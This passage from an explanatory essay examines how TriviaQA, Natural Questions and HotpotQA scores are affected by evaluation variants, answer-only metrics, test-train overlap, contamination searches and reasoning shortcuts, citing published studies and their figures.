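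This made the task harder in one respect, since the system now had to search about 13 million passages of Wikipedia. Lee and colleagues compared a standard keyword search with a search system they had trained. On Natural Questions, the trained system raised exact match from 26.5% to 33.3%. On TriviaQA, whose documents they had also discarded, the keyword search did slightly better, at 47.1% to 45.0%. They think this is because people who already know the answer put more hints into their questions, which gives a keyword search more to match. At this stage, a score on either dataset still reflected how well a system could find and read documents.

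But the open version no longer tests whether a system can tell that it has no answer, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues had considered a core part of the task. A system that gets every answerable question right but never holds back an answer would score 100% on the open version. In the original dataset, only about 36% of questions have a short or yes/no answer, so the same system's short answers would have a precision of about 0.36 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be about 53, which is below the 57.5 of a single human annotator.

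Evaluators then usually denied language models access to Wikipedia as well. Roberts and colleagues did this with T5, a Google language model that they trained further on each dataset's questions. They also tested T5 on the version of Natural Questions for reading systems, where its recall was 36.2, compared with 51.9 for the best system that could read the page. Recall counts only the answerable questions, so even this comparison didn't penalise T5 for answering when it should have declined.

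A closed-book score on Natural Questions reflects how many short facts, mostly found in Wikipedia, a model can recall when every question has an answer.

### TriviaQA without the documents

Joshi and colleagues mentioned a variant of TriviaQA in which some documents lack the answer and the system must learn when to abstain, but they left it for future work. TriviaQA therefore never tested abstention. It did test reading at first, but stopped doing so when researchers began using it to evaluate language models.

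Roberts and colleagues tested T5 models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. From the smallest model to the largest, exact-match scores rose from 23.8% to 42.3% on TriviaQA and from 25.9% to 32.6% on Natural Questions. They then trained the largest model further to fill in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, which raised its TriviaQA score to 51.0%. They concluded that these tests mainly measure trivia-style knowledge, and said they wanted to try tests that require reasoning.

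OpenAI's report on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), left out the extra training on each dataset. GPT-3 received each question either alone or after one or more solved examples. On Natural Questions it scored 14.6% with no examples, 23.0% with one and 29.9% with several. The model's parameters were the same each time, so the score doubled without the model storing any new facts. The report suggests that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data. A closed-book score therefore also depends on how well the prompt conveys the kind of answer expected.

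How much a model recalls depends heavily on its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual recall to estimate the number of parameters in models that outsiders can't inspect. It cites research using made-up facts that put a model's capacity at about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about two gigabytes.

A larger model doesn't always score higher. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the AI company DeepMind used TriviaQA and Natural Questions to measure how much factual knowledge its Gopher models had stored. The largest had 280 billion parameters and scored 20.1% on Natural Questions when given one example, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 23.0%. DeepMind suspected that GPT-3 did better because its training data included 50% more examples from Wikipedia.

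A high TriviaQA score is good evidence that a model has stored many facts of the kind quiz writers like, but weak evidence about how it handles documents it has never seen, a task many companies need models for.

### HotpotQA without the supporting facts

Evaluators of language models often leave out the part of HotpotQA's scoring that checks the supporting facts, the sentences needed to reach the answer. In *HotpotQA*, Yang and colleagues encouraged other researchers to report the supporting-fact score and the joint score along with the answer score. Some did at first. For example, *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019), which describes a system built for HotpotQA, uses the joint scores to measure overall performance. The closed-book HotpotQA scores reported for GPT-OSS-20B, however, cover only the answers.

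The choice of metric can change which system looks best. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) compares four systems on HotpotQA. The system with the highest exact match on answers (49.7%) had the lowest joint exact match (14.6%), while the system with the lowest exact match on answers (46.1%) had the highest joint exact match (22.8%).

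*Compiled Memory* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) is one of the few recent papers to score language models both ways. Rhodes and Kang gave each model ten paragraphs per question, as in HotpotQA's distractor setting. The table compares their results with the 2018 baseline.

| System | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA baseline (2018) | 59.0 | 66.6 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 60.0 | 48.6 |
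| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7 | 63.1 | 52.6 |

(Rhodes and Kang multiply the two F1 scores for each question instead of combining precision and recall first, but the results are the same whenever precision equals recall for either the answer or the evidence.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores about 10 points below the human score of 91.4 on answers alone, and 30 points below the human score of 82.6 on joint F1. The human scores are somewhat inflated, but someone who saw only the answer scores would still think the model much closer to human performance than someone who saw both would.

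The supporting-fact score partly measures whether a system has learned the annotators' habits, such as whether they usually marked an introductory sentence, so it does not show that Claude finds the evidence for only about half of its answers. The 2018 baseline was a far weaker system, but it picked supporting sentences better than either language model, probably because it had learned from about 90,000 questions with marked sentences, while the language models had only a prompt.

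An experiment by Rhodes and Kang supports this. They collected GPT-4o's mistakes on training questions, turned them into advice (for a comparison, cite the sentence with the compared value rather than the introduction), and added it to the prompt. Claude's supporting-fact F1 rose by 2.4 points, while its answer F1 rose by 0.3, which could be due to chance.

The supporting-fact score is an imperfect check, partly because a model can reach an answer in one way and then cite sentences it didn't use. But without that score, the test doesn't check the model's evidence at all. An answer-only score measures how often the model names the right person, place or thing, regardless of whether it connected two paragraphs, found a clue in one of them, or already knew the answer.

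### What researchers still use them for

Researchers were still using all three datasets in 2026 and often described the results in terms of broad abilities. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* treats exact match on TriviaQA and Natural Questions as a measure of factuality. Its authors identified the parts of two models that contributed most to creative writing, disabled them one at a time, and found that exact-match scores rose for several of them. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, a definition they admit is narrow.

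This is a reasonable use of the datasets, because it compares a model with a slightly altered copy of itself, and any wrong reference answers are wrong for both. The alteration could still improve exact match by changing how the model phrases its answers, without making them more accurate. The authors ruled out one version of this by checking that the answers hadn't become shorter. Their result concerns the recall of short facts, and doesn't show whether the altered model would invent fewer details in a long report or admit more often that it doesn't know.

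Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, needed questions that some models get right and others get wrong. They took 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and Natural Questions, used only the questions and reference answers, and gave the questions to ten models of widely different sizes. They then checked whether their estimate of a question's difficulty matched the number of models that answered it correctly. The design does not require the questions to be hard for the best models or to measure anything as broad as factuality.

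The use of HotpotQA in *KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is more open to doubt. Their system turns documents into a network of linked facts for a language model to consult, and they tested it on 500 HotpotQA questions as examples of complex multi-hop reasoning. The experiment can show that the system helps the tested models answer such questions, but Verma and colleagues would need evidence that the questions require reasoning to show that it helps the models reason. The models were Mistral, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which all came out in 2024 or earlier, and a result for GPT-3.5 may not carry over to a much stronger model.

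Many of these studies use small or old models, for which the datasets are far from saturated. TriviaQA, for example, separates small models well. With one example in the prompt, three models in DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* scored 0.6% at 44 million parameters, 14.2% at 1 billion, and 31.1% at 7.1 billion.

### Scores that rise together

The best general defence of benchmarks is that a model that does well on one tends to do well on dozens of others, which we wouldn't expect if flaws made most scores meaningless. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this pattern to put many benchmarks on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI, the research group where several of them work, uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

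They assume that each model m has a single capability C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Scores level off near 0% for much less capable models and near 100% for much more capable ones. The slope determines how quickly the score rises in between.

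The curve also explains why a benchmark that is saturated for strong models can still be informative for weak ones. Its steepness at a score p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. A small improvement in capability therefore raises the score about a third as much at 90% as at 50%, and about a fifth as much at 95%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so old and new models can be placed on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Progress can still be measured on this scale after any one benchmark saturates.

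They also checked whether the scale predicts something outside the 38 benchmarks. They used a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. A model's position on the scale predicted its time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). The R² was 0.75 for scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. So the combined scale contains information about what models can do, and more than a typical benchmark does alone.

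This supports the general claim that a model that scores higher across many benchmarks will probably do better on the next similar task. It is much weaker evidence that a particular benchmark measures the ability it is named for. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that showing this takes two kinds of evidence. Tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, should agree with each other (convergent validity), and should do so more than they agree with tests of other things (discriminant validity).

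Scores that all rise together provide the first kind of evidence but not the second. Larger models trained on more text tend to be better at recalling facts, reasoning and writing code, so even if models answered every HotpotQA question from memory, their HotpotQA scores would still rise along with their scores on real reasoning tests.

Ho and colleagues' model can't settle this because it gives each AI system only one number. They acknowledge that one number can't cleanly capture capability. In their data, for example, Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The overall number could therefore mislead someone choosing a model to work with images.

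Correlation also can't show whether every model's score is too high. Suppose a shortcut adds ten points to every model's score on a benchmark. The ranking and the correlations with other benchmarks stay the same, but each score now overstates the ability by ten points. The common scale can still help identify the better model if some of its benchmarks have this flaw. Whether that model is good enough to rely on depends on the level of its scores, which can be used to judge ability only if the five premises hold.

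## Questions the model has seen before

A high score is weaker evidence of ability if the model met the test questions in training. One TriviaQA test question asks which river Norwich is on, and the answer is the Wensum. A model could have learned this in three ways:

1. The dataset's own training part has a question that asks the same thing in slightly different words, and researchers trained the model on it. This is test-train overlap.
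2. Somebody posted the test question and its answer online, and the page ended up in the text the model was trained on. This is contamination.
3. The training text included an article about Norwich that mentions the Wensum.

A closed-book test is meant to measure how many facts a model has picked up, so it is fair for the model to use what it learned about Norwich from an article in its training text. In an open-book test, the same knowledge spoils the result, because the model can answer without reading the document and the evaluator can't tell. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions all draw heavily on Wikipedia, and most language models train on Wikipedia. Deleting every copy of the test questions from the training text therefore wouldn't make these datasets clean tests of reading again.

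### Near-duplicates in the training part

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured the overlap between training and test sets in TriviaQA and the open version of Natural Questions. Neither dataset has exact duplicates, but both were split at random, question by question, so if two people typed the same query in different words, one version could easily land in the training set and the other in the test set.

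They first counted answer overlap, where a reference answer to a test question is also a reference answer to some training question. This was true of 63.6% of test questions in Natural Questions and 71.7% in TriviaQA. TriviaQA's figure is higher partly because it lists an average of 13.7 reference answers per question, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions. Answer overlap is fairly harmless, since "David Bowie" can be the answer to many different questions, but it means a system could do well by picking from a list of answers seen in training.

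Question overlap means that a training question has the same meaning and answer as a test question. Software is bad at judging this, so Lewis and colleagues checked 1,000 test questions per dataset by hand. Three expert annotators looked through up to 50 training questions with similar answers for each test question. They found a repeat for 32.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions and 33.6% in TriviaQA. Two people who judged the same sample of 100 questions agreed 93% of the time.

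In a sample of 100 repeated questions, 81 differed from their match by only a word or two. For example, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" was paired with "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Only five took real understanding to match. In one of these pairs, the first question asks for the island where St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived, and the second asks for the island that has a monastery founded by Aidan and shares its name with a 1970s folk-rock band.

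Lewis and colleagues then split the test questions into three groups and scored several systems on each. FiD, short for Fusion-in-Decoder, is open-book and reads 100 retrieved passages per question. T5-11B, the largest of the T5 models, and BART, a smaller language model, are closed-book. All three were trained on the datasets' training sets. The two lookup systems find the training question most similar to the test question and return its answer instead of generating one.

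| Dataset and system | All questions | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions** (share of test) | 100% | 32.5% | 31.1% | 36.4% |
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup, trained similarity measure | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Lookup, word matching | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
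| **TriviaQA** (share of test) | 100% | 33.6% | 38.1% | 28.3% |
| FiD | 67.6 | 87.5 | 66.9 | 42.8 |
| BART | 26.7 | 67.3 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| Lookup, trained similarity measure | 28.9 | 81.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |

(The scores are exact match. The shares in the last two columns follow from the two overlap rates. T5-11B has no TriviaQA row because its makers had divided that dataset differently.)

The better lookup system beat BART by about two points on TriviaQA and matched it on Natural Questions. A lookup system can only give answers that appear in the training set, and BART hardly ever gave any others. Its score of 26.5 on Natural Questions therefore reflects almost entirely its memorisation of the training questions.

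T5-11B did better, but most of its score also came from repeats. Multiplying its score on each group by the group's share of the test gives

0.325 × 77.2 + 0.311 × 22.2 + 0.364 × 9.4 ≈ 25.1 + 6.9 + 3.4 = 35.4

About 25 of T5-11B's 36.6 points come from repeated questions. It scored only about 15% on the remaining questions, and 9.4% on those with new answers. The total calculated from the separate groups of questions is slightly below the reported 36.6, probably because the share of repeats was estimated from a sample.

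Deleting the repeats from T5-11B's training data might not lower its score by 25 points. The model could still answer some of those questions correctly, and questions that several people ask are probably easier. Lewis and colleagues also note that very common answers, such as countries and famous people, are rarer in the group with new answers. As a rough estimate, if T5-11B had scored 22.2% on the repeated questions, as it did on new questions with familiar answers, its overall score would have been about 18 points lower, which is still a drop of half.

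The overlap also hid much of the difference between systems. FiD beat T5-11B by 15 points on the whole test. On the questions that weren't repeats, the same calculation gives about 41% for FiD and 15% for T5-11B, a gap of 26 points. The gap was smaller on the whole test because both systems could answer most of the repeats.

These figures apply to systems trained on the datasets' training sets. GPT-3 and most later language models get a few examples in the prompt instead, so the overlap doesn't automatically help them. But the training sets are public too. If a developer removes the test questions from a model's training text but leaves in a web page with the training questions, that text could still contain reworded versions of about a third of the test questions.

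### Searching for copies

Researchers usually look for contamination by searching the training text for runs of words that also occur in the test. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020. The company had tried to remove such text before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports how much was left and whether it raised the model's scores. A test question counted as "dirty" if it shared a run of 8 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark, with any training document. OpenAI then compared GPT-3's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the clean questions.

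| Benchmark | Run length (words) | Share dirty | Score, all questions | Score, clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 17% | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Natural Questions | 11 | 1% | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 13 | 94% | 69.8 | 68.4 |

On this evidence, contamination made no difference to GPT-3's scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The contamination figure for SQuAD is high, but in every case that OpenAI inspected, the training text contained the Wikipedia passage but not the question and answer.

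*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* acknowledges a weakness in this comparison, which is that the clean questions may be easier or harder than the dirty ones for reasons unrelated to memorisation. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean questions. OpenAI suspected that the dirty questions were simply easier rather than memorised, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less room to memorise, showed a similar drop.

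Searching for long runs of words also misses reworded copies. The two questions about Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie* share a run of only six words, so OpenAI's search would not have matched them. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, tried to find out which search settings work best. They compared four ways of measuring overlap on 13 benchmarks, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and seven models whose training text they could search. They judged each method by the estimated performance gain, which is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the questions that the method marks as clean. (By this measure, GPT-3's gain was −0.1 points on TriviaQA and 0.1 on Natural Questions.)

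Searches for runs longer than eight tokens missed contamination that mattered, and so did searches that ignored text occurring only once. Singh and colleagues concluded that many developers had underestimated how much contamination affected their scores. OpenAI searched for runs of 10 and 11 words, which are longer than eight tokens, so its reassuring result for TriviaQA and Natural Questions is weaker than it looks. But Singh and colleagues' method picks the settings that show the largest gain, and with enough settings to choose from, some of that gain could come from luck or differences in question difficulty.

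Meta used this approach for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that 52% of Natural Questions was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score. This may be because the search matched text that doesn't give away the answer. Or the models may have already learned most of the answers from Wikipedia, so seeing the questions as well added little. If the second explanation is right, contamination may matter less for a test of well-known facts than for a maths test, where a memorised answer can replace a calculation that the model can't do.

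Outsiders usually can't search a model's training text, but they can search the public web pages that much of it comes from. For *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index of 46 terabytes of such text and searched it for entries from 24 benchmarks. They called an entry dirty if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared in the text. When checked against one large collection of filtered web pages, 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, were dirty.

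SQuAD had the highest figure, at 40.1%, but for reading tests Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so we should expect them to be on the web. The 40.1% is a reason to doubt SQuAD as a test of reading, but it doesn't show that models have memorised its questions. The 24 benchmarks did not include TriviaQA, HotpotQA or Natural Questions.

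The same index shows that none of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, was dirty in the older collections, but three were dirty in a web crawl from January 2025. Xu and colleagues traced such leaks to websites the benchmark had drawn on, quizzes that reused its questions, and papers and blog posts that quoted them as examples.

Developers still rely on this kind of search. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open language models, describes a search for runs of eight tokens that the developers' data shared with any of 208 benchmarks. The developers removed matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. In the part of the data with the most matches, 0.026% of documents matched. That is good evidence that the data contained few word-for-word copies, but not much evidence about reworded ones.

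In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. They then ran several developers' standard filters on the matches, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

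It is debatable whether all of this should count as contamination. One of Spiesberger and colleagues' examples is a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that any programmer might learn from, much as someone might learn about Norwich from an encyclopedia. They reply that training on such items improved scores on the same benchmark far more than on related ones, which suggests that the models had learned the benchmark's style of problem and not a broader skill.

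### Rewording the questions

An evaluator can check for memorisation without searching the training text, by changing the questions and seeing whether the score drops. A model that has only memorised the original wording should do worse on a new version. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested this by adding copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, to the training text of new models. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, but the gain did not carry over to modified versions of the problems, so it came from memorising the text.

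Evaluators of commercial models don't know what was in the training text, so a drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded MMLU questions for six leading models. Most became less accurate as the wording moved further from the original. Memorisation could explain this, but indirect questions may also be harder to understand.

The same study hid an answer option or a word from 513 questions and asked the models to fill it in. It counted an answer option as at least partly recalled if the model's version matched half of it or more. Combining this measure with two stricter ones, it classed an average of 72.5% of the questions as memorised, far above what random guessing would produce. But random guessing is too weak a baseline, because a model can use the rest of the question to make an informed guess. If a question asks for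 the best unit for distances between galaxies and shows the metre, the kilometre and the astronomical unit as options, a well-read model could guess that the missing one is the light-year without having seen the question. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches for the options, at 76.6%, yet it never reproduced a missing word exactly. The study interprets this as a sign of diffuse memory, but it is equally consistent with good guessing.

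A steady score on reworded questions doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the originals. T5-11B correctly answered 77.2% of the Natural Questions test questions that repeated a training question, even though each was worded differently from its match. A model that has stored the answer to a leaked question may still give it after a light edit to the wording.

### Writing new questions

A more thorough check is to write an entirely new test by the same method as the old one. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did this for SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, to look for a problem called adaptive overfitting. Researchers had spent years submitting models to the same SQuAD test and keeping the changes that raised the score. Some of those changes might have worked only because they suited the particular questions in that test. If so, the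 newest models' scores should drop the most on a new test.

Miller and colleagues sampled 48 new Wikipedia articles from the same list as SQuAD's builders, used versions from the same period, and gave crowdworkers nearly the same instructions. They ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on the new questions. F1 differed by only 1.5 points on average, and the ranking barely changed. XLNet, the best model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their score fell from 95.1 to 92.4. So the new questions were probably a little harder for both people and models, and there was no sign that the models had overfitted to the old ones.

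This is strong evidence against the common suspicion that years of competition alone make an old benchmark's scores meaningless. But it doesn't settle the question of contamination, for three reasons.

SQuAD's test questions were secret. Researchers submitted their models and got back a score, so no model could train on the questions. Evaluators of language models, by contrast, usually take their questions from public parts of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Miller and colleagues' own data suggest that training on public questions can affect scores. For nearly all the models, scores on SQuAD's public development questions closely matched scores on the secret test. The three exceptions had trained on the development questions.

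The new test also couldn't show whether having seen the passages before helped the models. BERT, for example, was trained on Wikipedia before it was trained on SQuAD. The passages in both tests come from Wikipedia, so any help from this would raise both scores and leave the gap between them unchanged. Miller and colleagues made three more tests, with passages from the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. The models lost an average of 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points of F1 on these, while the human score fell by 3 points at most. The models may have done worse partly because they hadn't seen these passages before, but differences in style could also be part of the reason.

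Finally, a model can learn a type of question as well as individual questions. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about the same on the other half, which it hadn't seen. Reworded copies had a similar effect. If someone had checked this model with newly written MuSR problems, it would probably have passed, although it didn't improve on a related test of detective stories. (That comparison is weak, because Olmo 3's score on the detective stories was close to chance to begin with.)

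### Inventing the documents

To test whether a model can read, an evaluator needs documents whose contents the model can't already know. For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) hired a company whose writers invented about 18,000 articles of roughly 1,000 words each, on topics such as local politics and cybersecurity, with fictional people and places. Other workers wrote five questions for each article, and about a fifth of the questions can't be answered from the article. Monteiro and colleagues released the dataset in five parts, the last in June 2025, so that model developers couldn't train on all of it at once.

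They tested 18 models on the first part, and most of them on TriviaQA with its Wikipedia documents for comparison. They also ran six models on both datasets without documents. The scores below are recall, measured word by word against the reference answer.

| Model | TriviaQA, with document | TriviaQA, without | RepLiQA, with document | RepLiQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
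| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |
| Mistral Small | 84.3 | 80.9 | 64.4 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 19.4 |

(The RepLiQA scores without documents leave out the questions that the article doesn't answer.)

On TriviaQA, GPT-4o scored 6 points higher without the accompanying document than with it. The documents can distract a model, and some don't support the answer. Only the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, gained much from them. So even when evaluators supply the documents, a strong model's TriviaQA score is almost no measure of how well it reads.

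Monteiro and colleagues also note that every model did worse on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA, and suggest that the models may be relying on memory instead of reading. That probably explains part of the gap. But many of RepLiQA's reference answers are whole sentences, which makes it harder to match every word, and TriviaQA accepts several versions of each answer. The comparison within RepLiQA is more informative. GPT-4o's recall rose from 8.6 without the article to 60.9 with it, so the model could read and use a document it had never seen.

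Long answers also tend to get higher recall because they are more likely to contain the right words by accident. This is probably why GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 34.7 without the articles, even though it exactly matched the reference answer on only 0.02% of questions. Answer length affects the ranking too. Mistral Large had the best recall on RepLiQA, but its F1 was 46.3, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o, which gave shorter answers.

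Even questions about invented documents may not be new to a model. RepLiQA includes a question about what the banshee is an omen of in folklore, and a model can answer "death" without reading the article. Some articles contain stray code or notes that a section was left out as instructed, which suggests that writers used a chatbot despite being told not to. A chatbot's inventions may be easier for another language model to guess. All five parts of the dataset have been public since June 2025, so newer models may have trained on them.

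## Multi-hop questions answered without multi-hop reasoning

A question is a poor test of an ability if a model can answer it without using that ability, even if the model has never seen the question before. Researchers call this way of reaching the answer a shortcut. HotpotQA is a well-studied case because its builders meant it to test a specific ability, combining facts from two paragraphs, and other researchers could check whether the questions required it.

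Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions for *HotpotQA* and estimated from them that about 6% of the test questions need only one paragraph. Within a year, three other teams had found shortcuts in a far larger share. The results differ partly because Yang and colleagues judged each question against the two paragraphs it was written from. A model in the distractor setting gets ten paragraphs and can assume that they contain the answer, so it only needs to find the most likely candidate.

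### The only animal in ten paragraphs

One HotpotQA question concerns the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a nature reserve that protects the habitat of a particular animal, and asks what people used to call that animal. The intended route has two steps:

1. A paragraph about the Lomako Forest Reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, gives its purpose as protecting bonobos.
2. A paragraph about the bonobo gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee.

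*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) lists the other eight paragraphs, which describe a French village, some small islands, and nature reserves and parks in France, Louisiana and the Caribbean. The question asks for an animal's former name, and only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. A reader can find "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee" in that paragraph without learning which animal lives in Lomako.

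The HotpotQA team made this more likely by searching for distractor paragraphs that shared words with the question. This question contains "Réserve Naturelle" but not "bonobo", so the search returned paragraphs about other reserves but none about other apes. These distractors make it harder to find the right reserve, a step the shortcut skips.

### Models that cannot combine paragraphs

To see how well shortcuts work, Min and colleagues built a model that can't do multi-hop reasoning. The model, based on Google's 2018 language model BERT, reads the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it produces a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It returns the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest score.

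This model scored an F1 of 67 on the development set, compared with 59 for the original HotpotQA baseline and 70 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time. When Min and colleagues kept only five words of each question, starting from the question word, F1 was still 52. For the bonobo question, those words are "What is the former name".

People can take the same shortcuts. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions, which are meant to require linking two paragraphs. Students who saw all ten paragraphs had an F1 of 87. Others, who saw the answer paragraph and the eight distractors but not the other linked paragraph, still had an F1 of 82.

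Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? (The paragraphs mention several universities.) |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? (Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held one.) |
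| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? (It had only one founder.) |
| Only ever one step | 8% | When did Poison release a certain album? |
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4% | – |

Comparison questions, about a fifth of the development set, need both paragraphs more often than bridge questions do. Min and colleagues classed 45% of them as always needing both, such as asking which of two writers was born first, and another 36% as sometimes needing both. The one-paragraph model did little better than chance on both groups. Across comparison and bridge questions, roughly 31% to 38% of the development set needs both paragraphs when a model is given the ten supplied. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 100 bridge questions, but it is far below the roughly 94% implied by the original estimate.

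Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence against the question separately and picked the best. It chose a sentence containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5% for a random choice. One question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A sentence about the Oberoi Group calls it "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", so matching words is enough to find it. The 57% somewhat overstates the model's success, since picking the right sentence is easier than picking the answer within it, as Chen and Durrett acknowledge.

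They also made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA, with nine names taken at random from the documents as wrong options. A model that saw the question and the options but no documents chose correctly 68% of the time, and two models that also read the documents scored only 69% and 70%. Random names are easy to rule out because many are the wrong type of thing, so more carefully chosen options would probably have lowered the score of the model that saw no documents.

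### Do models take the shortcut?

A model could still reason through both steps when a question allows a shortcut. Jiang and Bansal (2019) tested this with decoys in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, after finding shortcuts in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One question was what the football statistics body IFFHS voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A reader can find the answer, the World's Best Goalkeeper, by searching for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" without working out who the father is.

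To make a decoy, Jiang and Bansal copied the paragraph that contained the answer, changed the answer (to "World's Best Defender", for example), and replaced the name that linked it to the other paragraph. The shortcut now led to two answers, but a reader who knew that the father was Peter Schmeichel would have no reason to choose the decoy. They checked 50 altered examples and found no decoy that contradicted the true answer.

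A strong model's exact-match score fell from 42.3% to 26.7% when the paragraphs included decoys. For 96% of the questions it newly got wrong, its answer included text from a decoy. This is good evidence that the model had been using the shortcut. The score of a second model, which Jiang and Bansal had designed to reason in two steps, also fell, by 13 points.

Training the first model on examples with decoys raised its score on them to 37.7%, but an experiment by Min and colleagues suggests that it had not learned to reason in two steps. They replaced the original distractors with paragraphs that their one-paragraph model rated likely to contain the answer, and the model's F1 dropped from 67 to 47. Retraining it on distractors of this kind raised its F1 to 60. That model can't combine paragraphs however it is trained, so it must have used other cues.

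Another way to find out how a model reached an answer is to ask it about each step. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer ...?*, split 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into their two parts and checked the results by hand. For example, a model correctly answered 1999 when asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. But when asked which film this was, it chose *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

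Tang and colleagues tested three leading systems. When a system answered a question correctly, it still failed at least one part of that question 50% to 60% of the time by exact match, and 38% to 49% of the time by a looser measure that accepts small differences in wording.

Some of these failures probably don't come from shortcuts. The second part has the same answer as the whole question and names the missing link, so it should be easier. A system that gets the whole question right and the second part wrong may fail only because the wording changed. The pattern in the Guns N' Roses example, where only the first part is wrong, best fits a shortcut. By the looser measure, it accounts for 22% to 25% of each system's correct answers.

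### Removing parts of the input

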